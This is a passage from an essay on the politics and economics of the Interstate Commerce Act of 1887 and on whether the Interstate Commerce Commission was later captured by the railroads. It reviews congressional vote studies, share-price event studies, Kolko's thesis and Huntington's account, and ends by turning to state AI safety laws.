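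The 1887 Act is harder to interpret because its provisions favored several groups. Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1989), in *Regulation and the Theory of Legislative Choice*, argue that this resulted from how Congress works. Committee members can block proposals they dislike, and a bill needs a majority in both chambers. Short-haul shippers were stronger in the House and railroads were stronger in the Senate, so a bill that gave everything to one side could not pass.

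In this account, railroads wanted high rates on every trip. They opposed bans on pooling and on charging more for a shorter trip than a longer one, and they preferred a commission to fixed rules that courts would enforce. Shippers took the opposite side on pooling and the commission but were divided over the short-haul ban. That ban would help a farmer at a small station, but a merchant who shipped between big cities already had low competitive rates and might pay more.

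Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast tested the theory on two votes in the House. On 30 July 1886 the House chose John Reagan's stricter bill over Shelby Cullom's milder one by 134 to 104, and on 21 January 1887 it passed the compromise between them. Members from places with valuable farmland tended to support Reagan's bill, while those from places with a lot of railroad capital or high returns on that capital tended to oppose it.

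Poole and Rosenthal (1993), in *The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation*, reanalysed these votes and nine others from the same Congress. They expected a member's general politics to predict his vote better than the local railroad economy did. They gave each member two scores, based on every vote he cast in the House. The main score ran from southern Democrats at one end to New England Republicans at the other. The second separated northern farming districts from cities.

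During an 1884 debate, Abram Hewitt, a New York Democrat, described the main division. He complained that the House had resisted the gold standard and forced through a silver bill, and was now attacking commerce again by regulating railroads. If members treated these issues as parts of the same dispute, their votes on silver should predict their votes on railroads.

The table gives the percentage of votes that each method got right.

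| House vote | Guessing the majority side | Local economy | General politics | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace Reagan's bill with Cullom's, 27 July 1886 | 55 | 73 | 94 | 94 |
| Reagan's bill or Cullom's, 30 July 1886 | 56 | 81 | 92 | 96 |
| Take up the compromise, 17 January 1887 | 55 | 77 | 91 | 90 |
| Pass the compromise, 21 January 1887 | 83 | 82 | 84 | 84 |

Scores for general politics predicted the three close votes much better than the local economy did. On the final vote, neither did noticeably better than guessing. Because the railroad votes helped to determine the scores, Poole and Rosenthal checked for circularity by recalculating the main score from 161 earlier votes, only four of them on railroads. The recalculated score still correctly predicted 87% of the 30 July votes.

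Much of the pattern comes from the South, which earlier research had mostly ignored in favour of the lines between Chicago and New York. These are the percentages of members voting in favour:

| Region | Reagan's bill over Cullom's | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Former Confederacy | 93 | 91 |
| Border states | 94 | 90 |
| Ohio, Indiana, Illinois, Michigan, Wisconsin | 70 | 91 |
| Iowa, Kansas, Minnesota, Missouri, Nebraska | 56 | 87 |
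| Mid-Atlantic | 18 | 75 |
| New England | 5 | 50 |
| Far West | 0 | 93 |

Party mattered as well as region. House seats changed hands often. In the 1884 elections, Republicans took 43 seats from Democrats and lost 18 to them. When a district changed parties, its new member was likely to vote differently on Reagan's bill, even though the district had the same farms and railroads. District-wide averages can't explain that change in votes, but each party may have represented different people within the district.

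Poole and Rosenthal (1994), in *Congress and Railroad Regulation*, add evidence from the previous Congress, when the House voted separately on parts of Reagan's bill. Members rejected amendments to allow some rebates (73 to 130) and to remove the short-haul ban (90 to 128), as well as two to set up a commission instead (97 to 125 and 93 to 131). If local interests had decided these votes, members who represented long-haul shippers should have sided with the railroads on the short-haul ban and against them on the commission. But much the same members voted together each time.

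Disagreement over race came closer to splitting Reagan's supporters than any disagreement over freight did. James O'Hara, a Black Republican from North Carolina, proposed to ban racial discrimination in passenger service. His amendment passed 134 to 97, with most northern Democrats in favour and southern Democrats overwhelmingly against. The bill would probably have lost southern Democrats' support if the amendment had survived. The House then voted 132 to 124 to allow "separate but equal" facilities, and southern Democrats continued to support the bill.

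Members' general politics does not explain everything, however. In 1874 southern Democrats voted 31 to 1 against a House bill that would have created a federal board to set maximum rates. In July 1886 Democrats from the South and the border states voted 69 to 2 for Reagan's bill. The bills were different, and some of these Democrats may have changed their minds about the Constitution. Reagan had doubted that Congress could regulate railroads until the Supreme Court decided *Munn* in 1877. Poole and Rosenthal find that railroad votes fitted members' general politics poorly until the early 1880s and closely afterward. They think this happens to most issues as coalitions form, but they say they can't explain how.

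The two sides disagree less than it first appears. Poole and Rosenthal find the theoretical case for a bargain among railroads and shippers convincing, but they don't think it shows up in the votes, perhaps because the bargaining over the bill's economic terms happened beforehand. They also accept that economic interests can be part of general politics. The South was poor, and northern investors were taking control of its railroads, so southern members could see regulation as a way to move money from North to South.

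The data probably can't settle how much local railroad interests affected the vote. A member who served three terms cast about 900 votes, so his general politics can be measured precisely. The economic data were statewide averages, which hide the difference between a district full of isolated farms and one with a busy junction. With better local data, economic interests might explain more of the vote. But the three close votes make it hard to believe that the House divided mainly between members representing short-haul shippers and those representing long-haul shippers.

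### Whether *Wabash* changed the outcome

The Supreme Court decided *Wabash* in October 1886, between the two House votes that Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast analysed. Poole and Rosenthal explain that a change between the votes can't be attributed to the ruling, because members faced different choices. In July they were choosing between two bills, and in January between a compromise and no federal law.

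The House never voted on the same choice before and after *Wabash*, so its votes can't isolate the ruling's effect. A member who voted for Cullom's bill in July and for the compromise in January might have wanted a federal law more because the ruling had stopped states from regulating interstate rates. He might also have liked the compromise because it kept Cullom's commission, or have preferred any bill to nothing all along.

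Poole and Rosenthal think the debates before the *Wabash* ruling show that some federal law was coming anyway. Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1987) disagree. In *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*, they argue that *Wabash* ended a decade of stalemate. They point out that Congress produced a compromise within six weeks, and that a *New York Times* article two days after the ruling called the decision a very strong argument for national legislation.

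Both views have some merit. Both chambers had passed bills before *Wabash*, but they had also passed bills in early 1885 and failed to agree on one, so a law was not guaranteed. The ruling may have affected when Congress acted and how much each side would concede, and vote counts can't measure either effect.

### How a short-haul ban could help railroads

A railroad could obey a ban on charging more for shorter trips than for longer ones by lowering its short-haul rates, raising its long-haul rates, or doing some of each. Gilligan and colleagues show that the ban could leave some railroads better off, even if they never agreed on prices.

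In their model, several railroads compete for long-haul freight between two big cities, and each has a monopoly over some small stations along its own line. Without the ban, a railroad can cut its long-haul rate to win freight from rivals and keep its short-haul rate high. The ban requires it to give the small stations the same cut, which makes competing for long-haul freight more expensive.

Suppose a railroad carries 100 carloads of long-haul freight and 100 of short-haul freight, all at $26 a carload, and each extra carload costs $15 to carry. If it cuts the long-haul rate to $25, it wins 15 more carloads from its rivals. The new carloads earn $150 above their cost, and the railroad earns $100 less on the long-haul freight it already had. Its profit rises by $50, so it lowers the rate.

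Under the ban, the railroad also has to charge the small stations $25. If they ship no more than before, it loses another $100, which turns the $50 gain into a $50 loss, so it does not cut its long-haul rate. Its rivals make similar calculations, and the long-haul rate stays higher than it would have been without the ban.

The ban's effect depends on how railroads compete. If competition is so strong that a railroad can't affect the long-haul rate, the ban lowers the short-haul rate to that level. Otherwise, short-haul rates fall and long-haul rates rise. Railroads can gain or lose, depending on how much they earn from each kind of traffic and how customers respond. Short-haul shippers gain in every version of the model, and long-haul shippers lose when their rates rise.

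This is the multiple-interest explanation of the Act, in which a farmer at a small station and the railroad that served him could both benefit at the expense of a Chicago merchant. It fits the broad movement of prices after 1887, when short-haul rates fell and long-haul rates rose somewhat.

### What happened to railroad shares

Rates alone can't show whether railroads gained, because profits also depend on costs and traffic. Share prices can help, because they reflect the profits that investors expect in the future. If news about regulation raises a railroad's share price by more than the general state of the market would predict, investors presumably think the regulation will help it. An event study tries to measure that difference, which economists call an abnormal return. A simple version is this regression:

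R − F = a + bM + gN + e

R is the return on a railroad's shares in a given month, F is the return on a safe loan, and M is the return on the general stock market minus F. N is 1 in months with important news about regulation and 0 otherwise. The researcher estimates a, b and g from several years of data, and e is the part of the return that the equation doesn't explain. The abnormal return in the news months is g.

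For example, suppose that a is 0 and that a railroad's shares usually move 1.5 times as much as the market. In the month of the news, the market beats the safe loan by 2%, so the railroad's shares should beat it by 3%, but they beat it by 8%. The abnormal return is 5%. If the shares were worth $10 million, investors thought the news had added about $500,000 to the railroad's value.

Gilligan and colleagues applied this method to monthly data from 1884 to 1888, with extra controls for bank clearings, iron production and the price level. They looked at five groups of railroads and one group of coal companies, which stood in for short-haul shippers. Their news months were October and November 1886, around *Wabash*, and April and May 1887, when the ICC was starting to interpret the short-haul ban. The 1987 working paper gives these abnormal returns, in percent a month, with standard errors (a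 measure of how uncertain each estimate is) in brackets:

| Shares | October–November 1886 | April–May 1887 |
|---|---|---|
| Coal companies | 9.1 (4.7) | 6.7 (4.8) |
| Lines between Chicago and the East | 3.3 (3.1) | 7.7 (3.1) |
| Iowa lines | 0.2 (2.6) | 2.1 (2.6) |
| Southern lines | 10.0 (3.1) | 0.1 (3.1) |
| Western lines | 1.2 (2.5) | 3.4 (2.6) |
| Mainly short-haul lines | 1.5 (2.9) | 2.6 (2.9) |

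Every estimate is positive, as expected if both railroads and short-haul shippers gained. But only two of the ten railroad estimates are more than twice their standard error, a common threshold for statistical significance, so the other eight could easily be due to chance.

The working paper also compares the five railroad groups. Gains were larger where railroads earned high returns on their capital, which Gilligan and colleagues treat as a sign of local monopolies. Gains were smaller where farmland was valuable and farmers probably had more influence over state regulators. They were not larger for the groups whose cartels had been least stable, which counts against the idea that the Act helped railroads mainly by stabilizing cartels. This is weak evidence because five groups are very few for testing three explanations.

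The published version, *The economic incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* (1990), reports a different result for 1887. It still finds that shares responded to the coming Act much as the short-haul theory predicts, but also that the ICC's early interpretations took away some of the railroads' gains. It acknowledges that this second finding does not fit the idea that the short-haul ban was an important part of early regulation. The published result deserves more weight than the working paper's, but the change suggests that the estimates for 1887 are sensitive to how the researcher sets up the test.

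The news is hard to interpret. The ICC did not announce its strict reading of the short-haul ban until 15 June 1887, after the working paper's April and May window, and in its early months it was still granting temporary exemptions. *Wabash* is ambiguous too, because it freed railroads from state control of interstate rates but also made a federal law more likely. Investors might have welcomed the first effect and disliked the second.

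Prager's *Using Stock Price Data to Measure the Effects of Regulation* (1989) covers a longer period. It finds that the Act raised railroad share prices significantly, and that court rulings in the 1890s lowered them by severely restricting the ICC's powers. The second finding is a useful check on the first, because if the ICC had been hurting railroads, share prices should have risen when courts weakened it.

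Prager concludes that railroads welcomed regulation because it helped them enforce cartel-like agreements. Her results support the view that investors thought the ICC was good for railroads, but they don't show why. The 1890s ruling in *Alabama Midland* left the short-haul ban covering very little. Investors who valued the ban because it discouraged rate cuts would have been just as disappointed as those who valued the ICC as the manager of a cartel.

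All of these studies depend on knowing when investors learned of a change in regulation. *Measuring the Effects of Regulation with Stock Price Data* (Binder, 1985) examined twenty major changes since 1887 and found that stock price tests had little power to detect any effect, because investors had usually anticipated the formal announcements. If investors already thought a law was 80% likely to pass, and the law would make a share worth 10% more, most of that increase would have happened before it passed.

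Share prices also respond to how news differs from what investors expected, and investors may already have expected some regulation. Suppose a share would be worth $100 with no regulation, $80 under Reagan's bill and $95 under the compromise. If investors are sure that one of the two bills will pass and think each is equally likely, the share trades at $87.50. When the compromise passes, the share rises almost 9% to $95, although it is still worth $5 less than it would be with no regulation. Some of the increase in 1886 and 1887 may have been relief at avoiding Reagan's bill, which the House had voted for only a few months earlier.

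### Cartels and the total effect on welfare

Older research looked directly at freight rates. Paul MacAvoy's *The Economic Effects of Regulation* (1965) studied the cartels of the main eastern railroads before 1900. Gilligan and colleagues list it among the studies that credit the ICC with sustaining railroad monopolies. Those studies cite evidence that long-haul rates became higher and more stable after 1887.

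The Act could have had this effect even though it banned pooling. A cartel is fragile because each member can win business by secretly undercutting the agreed rate. The Act banned secret discounts and made railroads publish their rates, so cheating became riskier and easier for rivals to spot. But the ban on pooling made collusion harder, because railroads in a pool had been less tempted to cheat when they had to share any extra traffic or the earnings from it.

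Thomas Ulen objected in 1983 that long-haul rates could have risen for other reasons. Demand for freight was strong and steady after 1887, which could have made private agreements easier to keep without help from the ICC. Comparing rates before and after 1887 can't easily separate these explanations, because the Act applied to all the major interstate railroads at once and left no similar group for comparison.

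Robert Spann and Edward Erickson agreed with MacAvoy in 1970 and tried to weigh the gains from regulation against the losses. Richard Zerbe did the same in 1980 and questioned the statistics behind their conclusion. Such estimates are fragile because they depend heavily on how much traffic responds to a change in rates.

Suppose, for instance, that an extra carload costs $15 to carry. Regulation lowers the short-haul rate from $30 to $25, and short-haul traffic rises from 100 carloads to 110. Shippers gain $525 and the railroad loses $400, for a net gain of $125. Regulation also raises the long-haul rate from $20 to $25. If long-haul traffic falls from 100 carloads to 80, shippers lose $450 and the railroad gains $300, for a net loss of $150. Shippers and the railroad together are then $25 worse off. But if long-haul traffic falls only to 90 carloads, the net loss on long hauls is $75, and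 together they are $50 better off.

Researchers disagree mostly about the early years of regulation. Kanazawa and Noll report that research on the period after the First World War finds substantial waste, because rates for different goods and kinds of transport no longer matched costs closely enough.

### What the numbers imply about capture

These studies make it hard to argue that the railroads simply wrote the 1887 Act. Southern House members supported Reagan's bill most solidly, while nearly all members from New England, where railroads in some states earned unusually high returns, opposed it. Even on the final vote, members from places with a lot of railroad capital or high railroad returns were somewhat less likely to vote yes. This counts against the theory that the compromise was a bargain that gave railroads much of what they wanted. But votes don't show who suggested a clause or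 persuaded a committee to drop one, so railroads could still have had a large influence on the details.

There is a better case that many railroads gained from the Act. Both share-price studies suggest that they did, and the short-haul model shows how they could have gained without plotting to. It is less clear how much they gained, or whether they would have done better with no federal law. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that railroads gained and shippers as a whole lost, since short-haul rates fell and coal companies' shares also rose.

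The railroads may also have come to dominate the ICC later, whatever they wanted in 1887. Votes in Congress can't test this, and the monthly share data of Gilligan and colleagues end in 1888. Prager's results reach into the 1890s, but railroad shares would fall when the ICC lost power whether its commissioners favoured the railroads or just applied a law that happened to suit them. To tell which was true, a researcher would have to compare the railroads' requests to the ICC with its decisions, and find out why it made them.

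## Archives and the Commission's record: was the ICC captured?

In December 1892 Richard Olney, a Boston corporation lawyer, advised Charles Perkins, president of the Chicago, Burlington & Quincy Railroad, against trying to abolish the ICC. Olney expected the commission to become "a sort of protection against hasty and crude legislation hostile to railroad interests". In *The Marasmus of the ICC*, Huntington (1952) calls Olney far-sighted because, in Huntington's view, the railroads later followed this advice and benefited from it.

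The ICC was five years old and doing badly in court. In January 1892, the Supreme Court had let a grain merchant refuse to tell a grand jury whether railroads had given him secret discounts. Olney thought such a weak commission would satisfy the public's demand for supervision while supervising little, and would favor the railroads more as it aged.

The letter is good evidence that one well-connected railroad lawyer saw a use for the ICC. It also suggests that the president of a large railroad had to be talked out of attacking the commission. But Olney was making a prediction about a weak agency, so his letter can't show what the commissioners did after Congress strengthened it in 1906. To find that out, historians have had to compare what the railroads asked for with what the ICC gave them.

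### Kolko's case that railroads wanted regulation

Gabriel Kolko, a socialist historian, went much further than Olney in a 1965 book on the years from 1877 to 1916. *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916* (Harbeson, 1967), a critical article with the same main title as the book, sets out his thesis. Kolko called the railroads "the most important single advocates of federal regulation", rejecting the older view that farmers and other shippers had won regulation over the railroads' resistance. He argued that the railroads wanted the government to stabilize rates and profits because they could not do so themselves. He also argued that they preferred federal regulators to state ones, whom they considered more punitive and harder to influence.

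Kolko did not claim that the railroads had started the movement, and he accepted that no law could have passed without shippers' support. But he thought shippers disagreed so much that the railroads could always find some to speak for them.

Much of Kolko's evidence comes from the words of railroad men. He reported that few of those who testified to a House committee in 1882 opposed all legislation. Albert Fink, who ran the railroads' pools, was one of the witnesses, and Kolko quoted him as asking Congress to legalise the pools. Kolko also quoted an 1884 letter by Charles Francis Adams Jr., who was about to testify on regulation as president of the Union Pacific. Adams wrote that an efficient commission could "work out of it whatever was necessary." Murray Rothbard, a libertarian economist who admired Kolko's work, cites an earlier letter in *The Progressive Era*, published by the Mises Institute.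 In that letter, from 1876, Fink doubted that railroads could cooperate voluntarily and thought they might need some government authority to hold them together.

The Elkins Act of 1903 fits Kolko's thesis best. It strengthened the ban on rebates (secret discounts for favoured customers), and railroads supported it. Suppose a railroad publishes a rate of $50 a carload and carries 100 carloads, but refunds $10 on each of the 40 that belong to a large oil refiner. It collects $4,600. If the law ends the rebates and traffic stays the same, the railroad collects $5,000 without changing its published rate.

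Harbeson accepts that railroads earned more once the rebates ended, but replies that nobody had shown that published rates rose significantly or that earnings were unreasonable, even though court rulings had left the ICC with little control over rates at the time. He asks whether regulation was a conspiracy or served the public interest. Railroad support doesn't settle that question, because a law that helped the railroads could help others too. The Elkins Act also benefited small refiners who had been paying $50 while their biggest rival paid $40.

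### Which objections to Kolko succeed

Some of Kolko's quotations are misleading. Bradley and Donway, writing from a free-market standpoint, compare several of them with the originals in *Gabriel Kolko's "Political Capitalism"*. Fink told the 1882 committee that if the railroads' voluntary efforts failed and government had to act, the first step "to that end" should be to legalise the pools. Kolko cut those three words, which made a conditional suggestion look like an immediate request. On the next page of his testimony, Fink said it would be much better for government not to interfere yet, and perhaps not ever.

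Kolko also said that a lawyer for the Philadelphia and Reading Railroad had apparently written an 1876 House bill against rebates. Bradley and Donway treat that bill as the start of the drive for a federal law, and they trace Kolko's claim to an unsigned newspaper column from 1880. The column misspelled the name of the railroad's president, Franklin Gowen, and described him as a supporter of John Reagan's bill. Another newspaper reported on the same day that Gowen had given the bill "one of the severest poundings it has yet had".

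Kolko quoted Adams accurately but left out the pressure he was under. In 1885 Adams recommended to a Senate committee that a federal commission should only investigate and publish, as his own board had done in Massachusetts. The senators made clear that this was not enough. Adams then accepted some minor rules, such as a ban on free passes, and suggested a commission whose powers could develop slowly. He had explained in the 1884 letter that a somewhat stronger commission could head off "a demand for extreme legislation."

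A railroad president who preferred no law to a weak commission, and a weak commission to strict rules, would support the commission once he expected Congress to pass something. His testimony wouldn't show what he would have chosen freely. This is the most important objection to Kolko, because it applies to nearly everything railroad men told Congress in the 1880s. McCraw (1975), in *Regulation in America*, notes that the historians Lee Benson and Thomas Cochran, who studied the period before Kolko, had found railroad men's support for regulation somewhat reluctant.

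Still, Bradley and Donway overstate how free-market Fink was. They say he only wanted courts to enforce pooling contracts, which they consider compatible with free markets. But a pool was a kind of cartel, and Fink did want the government's help with it, at least as a fallback. The 1887 Act banned pooling instead.

Edward Purcell objected in 1967 that no single group was behind the Act. Many kinds of businessmen wanted federal help, and the help they wanted depended on how the new national market affected them. Pennsylvania's independent oil producers wanted to stop rebates, for example, while New York merchants resented rates that favoured rival ports. Kolko could answer that the railroads exploited these divisions, but he would need evidence that they manipulated the merchants who agreed with them, since those merchants may just have had the same interests.

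Purcell's objection fits the votes in Congress, where the South backed the strictest bill most solidly. It is compatible with a narrower version of Kolko's thesis, that many railroad leaders accepted a federal commission and some saw advantages in it. His claim about escaping state regulation is also partly right. Even Bradley and Donway grant that once railroads spanned the continent, their owners sought consistent national rules and accepted more regulation to get them.

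### The rate increases that the ICC refused

The ICC's decisions are a bigger problem for Kolko than his quotations. In 1910 the eastern railroads asked the ICC for a 10% increase in freight rates. Louis Brandeis, who later wrote the Supreme Court's opinion on firebox doors and cab curtains, represented the shippers. The ICC refused the increase even though Brandeis conceded that the railroads needed more money. He claimed that they could save $1 million a day through "scientific management". Phillip Longman considers this claim utterly unfounded, according to *Killing the Railroads*, the Wilson Quarterly's summary of his article.

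For years, according to Huntington, the Commission denied the railroads' further requests for general rate increases or granted only a small part of them. Wholesale prices began to rise sharply in 1916, but the railroads got no substantial relief until March 1918.

Albro Martin argued in 1971 that these refusals deprived railroads of capital and began their long decline. Longman similarly says that the average inflation-adjusted price of moving a ton of freight one mile fell by nearly 24% after 1897, while traffic grew. Railroads had to borrow to expand, and by the mid-1910s many large ones were in desperate financial condition.

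The dates don't quite support this. The ICC could not set any rate before 1906, so it can't have caused the first nine years of the fall. Huntington's figures show freight rates keeping roughly in line with wholesale prices from 1908 to 1915, so most of the squeeze would have come in 1916 and 1917. McCraw also thinks Martin gave too little weight to trucks, cars, electric railways and airlines, which later took much of the railroads' business.

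Martin may therefore be wrong about the decline but right about the ICC's attitude. If the railroads had wanted federal regulation to stabilise their profits, it was certainly not doing so by 1916, when Kolko's book ends. But the refusals don't show that the commissioners were neutral. Longman says they found it hard to resist farmers' demands for low rates, and Huntington thinks they were repaying the farmers and shippers who supported the agency.

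### The ICC's new friends after 1920

Huntington argued that an agency needs political allies to protect its budget and powers, and that the ICC changed allies after the First World War. By then it had ended the worst discrimination, so shippers had less reason to fight for it. Farmers were losing influence as cities grew, and Presidents Harding and Coolidge had little interest in strict regulation. The ICC turned to the railroads. By 1952 trucks and aircraft were overtaking the railroads, and Huntington thought that the agency was declining along with its ally. ("Marasmus" is a medical term for wasting away.)

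Railroads defended the ICC. In 1950 President Truman proposed to concentrate administrative power in the chairmen of the ICC and five other commissions, and to choose those chairmen himself. Railroad witnesses and their associates dominated the Senate hearings, and the Senate rejected the plan for the ICC by 66 votes to 13. Huntington says that railroad support spared the ICC a change that the other five commissions underwent. His footnote contradicts this, since the Senate rejected the plan for the Federal Communications Commission on the same day, though by a much narrower margin.

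In return, Huntington argued, the ICC let railroads charge more. These are his figures for average freight rates and wholesale prices, both set at 100 in 1913. The last column shows their ratio.

| Year | Freight rates | Wholesale prices | Rates relative to prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1924–1929 | about 165 | about 140 | 118 |
| 1945 | 173.8 | 151.6 | 115 |
| 1949 | 231.2 | 222.1 | 104 |
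| 1950 | 229.5 | 231.4 | 99 |

He called the gap between rates and prices "the price of railroad support". The ICC's decisions had changed markedly since the 1910s. It last refused a general rate increase outright in 1926, and during the Depression it let rates rise slightly between 1929 and 1932 while wholesale prices fell by more than 30%.

But the gap is a poor measure of capture. The fair-return rule of 1920 required part of the increase in rates. The comparison also starts in 1913, in the middle of the years when the ICC was refusing increases. If rates were too low then, as Martin believed, some of the later gap was a correction. The gap had also disappeared by 1950, when the ICC was supposedly still beholden to the railroads.

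By 1945, at least, railroads had a clear reason to prefer the federal regulator, because state regulators allowed fewer rate increases than the ICC did. Huntington reports that the ICC repeatedly used its power over local rates to extend federal increases to traffic within a state, and that the railroads generally favoured this growth of federal authority. Alabama resisted most stubbornly and won a case in the Supreme Court in 1945.

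### Trucks, barges and the 1935 law

The best evidence that the ICC served the railroads is its treatment of their competitors. In 1932 it told Congress that there was almost no demand to protect shippers from high trucking charges. It reported that the demand for regulation came "chiefly from the railroads", which wanted minimum charges rather than maximum ones. The ICC endorsed regulating trucks that same year.

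Railroad representatives helped draft the Motor Carrier Act, which passed in 1935. Most truckers initially opposed it, as did the main farm organisations and most industrial shippers. The American Trucking Associations eventually agreed to it after the ICC promised to put truckers under a separate bureau. The ICC later stripped that bureau of several functions.

The Act made it hard to start a trucking company. *Elizabeth Warren's Terrible Model for Tech Regulation* (Boehm 2024) cites the economist Thomas Gale Moore, who wrote that existing companies easily got the certificates they needed to cross state lines, while new ones found it extremely difficult. Moore overstates how easy it was for existing companies. Huntington reports that the ICC also denied certificates to many truck lines already operating, and restricted where others could go and what they could carry.

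The ICC also made it harder for truckers to compete on price. It usually let a railroad cut its rate to the added cost of carrying the freight, but it made truckers also cover a share of their overheads. Suppose a load adds $20 to a railroad's costs and $18 to a trucker's, and the trucker's share of overheads is $5. The trucker can't charge less than $23, so the railroad can win the load by charging $21, even though the truck could have carried it more cheaply.

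Hadley's argument about half-empty oyster cars explains why a railroad might sensibly charge little more than its added cost, but not why the ICC should forbid a trucker to do the same.

Ship and barge operators had similar complaints. From 1930 to 1934, railroads filed 136 requests to charge more for a short trip than for a longer one so they could match water rates on the longer trip. By April 1935 the ICC had granted 88 and denied 19. In 1940 Congress gave the ICC control over most water carriers. As before, the railroads supported the change, while the farm organisations and most of the carriers opposed it.

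### Collective ratemaking

Competing railroads agreed on many of their rates through rate bureaus before filing them with the ICC. A railroad that wanted to cut a rate normally proposed it to its rivals first. In most industries this would have been illegal price-fixing, and the Supreme Court had held in 1897 that the antitrust laws applied to railroads too.

Before 1920 the ICC sometimes helped enforce those laws. In 1914 it condemned the New Haven railroad's "policy of transportation monopoly" and gave its hearing records to the Justice Department. It behaved very differently after the main western railroads signed an agreement in 1932 that set up elaborate procedures for settling rate disputes. Members of the ICC knew about the agreement for eleven years but never asked for a copy. The Justice Department learned of it in 1943 and requested a copy on 9 April. The railroads supplied one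 on 14 April, filed the agreement with the ICC that day, and cancelled it nine days later.

The department sued 47 railroads and two of their associations. The ICC meanwhile lobbied Congress for the power to exempt rate bureaus from the antitrust laws. Congress granted it in 1948 by passing the Reed-Bulwinkle Act over President Truman's veto.

The ICC could defend this in good faith by arguing that shippers may not need competition to protect them if a public agency reviews every rate, and that sudden rate cuts can favour one town over another. But it had not tried to find out what the western railroads had agreed, so it had no basis for saying that its review protected anybody. Together with the trucking decisions, this episode comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's strict definition of capture.

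Huntington wanted to abolish the independent ICC and put separate commissions for railroads, trucks and water carriers under the Secretary of Commerce. Ernest Williams disputed this plan the following year. Huntington replied in *The ICC Re-Examined* that Williams had not defended the existence of the ICC as such.

### From one agency's history to a general theory

In 1955 the political scientist Marver Bernstein generalized accounts like Huntington's into a life cycle for regulatory commissions. A commission begins in a long political struggle and is energetic in its youth. As it matures, the public loses interest and the commission settles into a comfortable relationship with the industry. In old age it declines. Olney had predicted much the same thing in 1892.

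The ICC fits this pattern only roughly. Courts kept it weak when it was young, and it was toughest on the railroads when it was about 20 to 30 years old. It changed after a war, a new statute and a change of presidents, so it is hard to say that age was the cause.

George Stigler's 1971 theory of regulation depends on incentives. Suppose a rule that keeps new truckers off a route raises freight bills by $1 million a year, and 100,000 customers share the cost. Each loses $10, which is too little to justify a trip to Washington. If one railroad gains $500,000 of that, it can afford a full-time lobbyist. Stigler expected industries to use this advantage to get price-fixing, barriers to new firms and limits on substitutes.

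He tested the idea on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be looser where farmers owned many trucks, and where railroads had less to fear from trucks because they mostly carried freight over long distances. That supports his view that organised interests shaped the rules, though in farm states the winners were often the railroads' opponents. It is also evidence that state legislatures were subject to the pressures that people blame for capturing the ICC.

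McCraw traces some of the University of Chicago economists' interest in capture to Kolko. But Stigler's theory could be right even if Kolko's account of 1887 is wrong, because an industry can fight a law and later learn to use it.

### Why the railroads declined anyway

Railroads lost ground for decades under the ICC. Boehm says that the industry "quickly" captured the agency and also blames the ICC's cartel for much of the industry's decline. The ICC's refusals in the 1910s rule out "quickly", but capture and decline can both be true, because an industry can ask for protection that later harms it. From 1940 the ICC granted railroads exactly what they requested in every important passenger-fare case that Huntington found. By 1952 coach fares in the East had risen by almost 69%, and some rail fares were higher than the competing air fares.

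Other decisions are harder to explain as capture by the railroads. In the 1960s, for example, the ICC delayed the Southern Railroad's cheaper grain car for four years. By then the ICC seems to have been protecting all the carriers it regulated from one another. This protection also benefited truckers who already had certificates by keeping newer firms out.

### Novak's objection and the ICC as a court

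The legal historian William Novak thinks capture theorists have the history wrong, because the people who designed American regulation thought constantly about corporate influence. Wallach reports that Novak criticizes writers from Huntington and Bernstein to Kolko and Stigler for assuming that these designers never thought about it. Reformers created agencies partly to get around companies' influence over legislatures, as Carpenter and Moss explain in introducing Novak's chapter.

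Reagan's fear that the railroads would control appointments to a commission supports Novak. But Novak's point is about what the designers intended, and a commission can be captured even if its designers tried to prevent it.

Supporters of the 1887 Act also made the ICC resemble a court. Critics had argued that only courts could decide disputes over private rights, so Congress gave the ICC hearings and formal complaints, and provided for its members to be paid in the same way as federal judges. President Cleveland chose Thomas Cooley, a former Michigan judge, to lead it. Federal courts reviewed the ICC's work. Railroads won 32 of the 35 rate disputes that had reached those courts by 1905, according to figures from the economist Hugo Meyer cited in *When Law and Economics Was a Dangerous Subject* (Giocoli 2015).

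This offers a different explanation for some decisions that look like capture. In 1925, for instance, Congress passed a resolution asking for lower rates on farm products, and the ICC used it to cut rates for California growers. The Supreme Court overturned the cut in 1930 because it considered the resolution only an expression of opinion, so the railroads kept their higher rates even though the commissioners had ruled against them.

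An agency that works like a court also depends on the parties who appear before it. Railroads could afford to send lawyers and statistics to every important hearing, while a farmer who paid a few extra dollars could not. In 1931, Commissioner Joseph Eastman complained to his colleagues about the idea that the ICC was just a jury choosing between the parties' evidence. The ICC could hire its own counsel to argue in general rate cases, but Huntington found that it did so only in the years before 1918, when it was refusing most increases. Its decisions could therefore favour the railroads without any commissioner intending it.

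Court-like habits can't explain everything the ICC did, though. It lobbied Congress to regulate the railroads' competitors and to exempt the railroads from the antitrust laws, and courts don't lobby on behalf of one party.

The evidence points to different conclusions in different periods. It is thinnest for the last one, because Huntington wrote in 1952.

| Period | Best evidence for capture | Best evidence against | Verdict |
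|---|---|---|---|
| 1887 to 1897 | Olney and Adams saw a commission as protection from harsher laws, and railroad shares rose around the time of the Act | Railroads fought the ICC's orders in court | Weak, but not captured |
| 1906 to 1917 | Many railroad leaders preferred national rules to state ones | The ICC refused most of what railroads asked for in general rate cases | Not captured by railroads, and probably closer to shippers |
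| 1920 to 1940 | The ICC backed the trucking law that railroads wanted, held truckers to stricter pricing rules and ignored the 1932 rate agreement | It cut freight rates by 10% in 1922 and refused an increase in 1926, and the 1920 Act required it to consider railroads' returns | Doubtful in the 1920s, but likely in the 1930s on matters of competition |
| 1940 to 1980 | The ICC lobbied for the antitrust exemption and approved the passenger fares that railroads requested | It suspended a wartime freight increase in 1943 and delayed the Southern's grain car, and many railroads were failing by the 1970s | Likely in the 1940s, but later closer to protecting every established carrier |

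## The texts of the state AI safety laws

In *Wabash*, Justice Miller worried that state railroad laws would conflict, though he could not point to two that did. Critics of state AI laws have a similar worry, and the laws on frontier developers are few enough to check line by line for conflicts. Three states had enacted such a law by late October 2026, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets.

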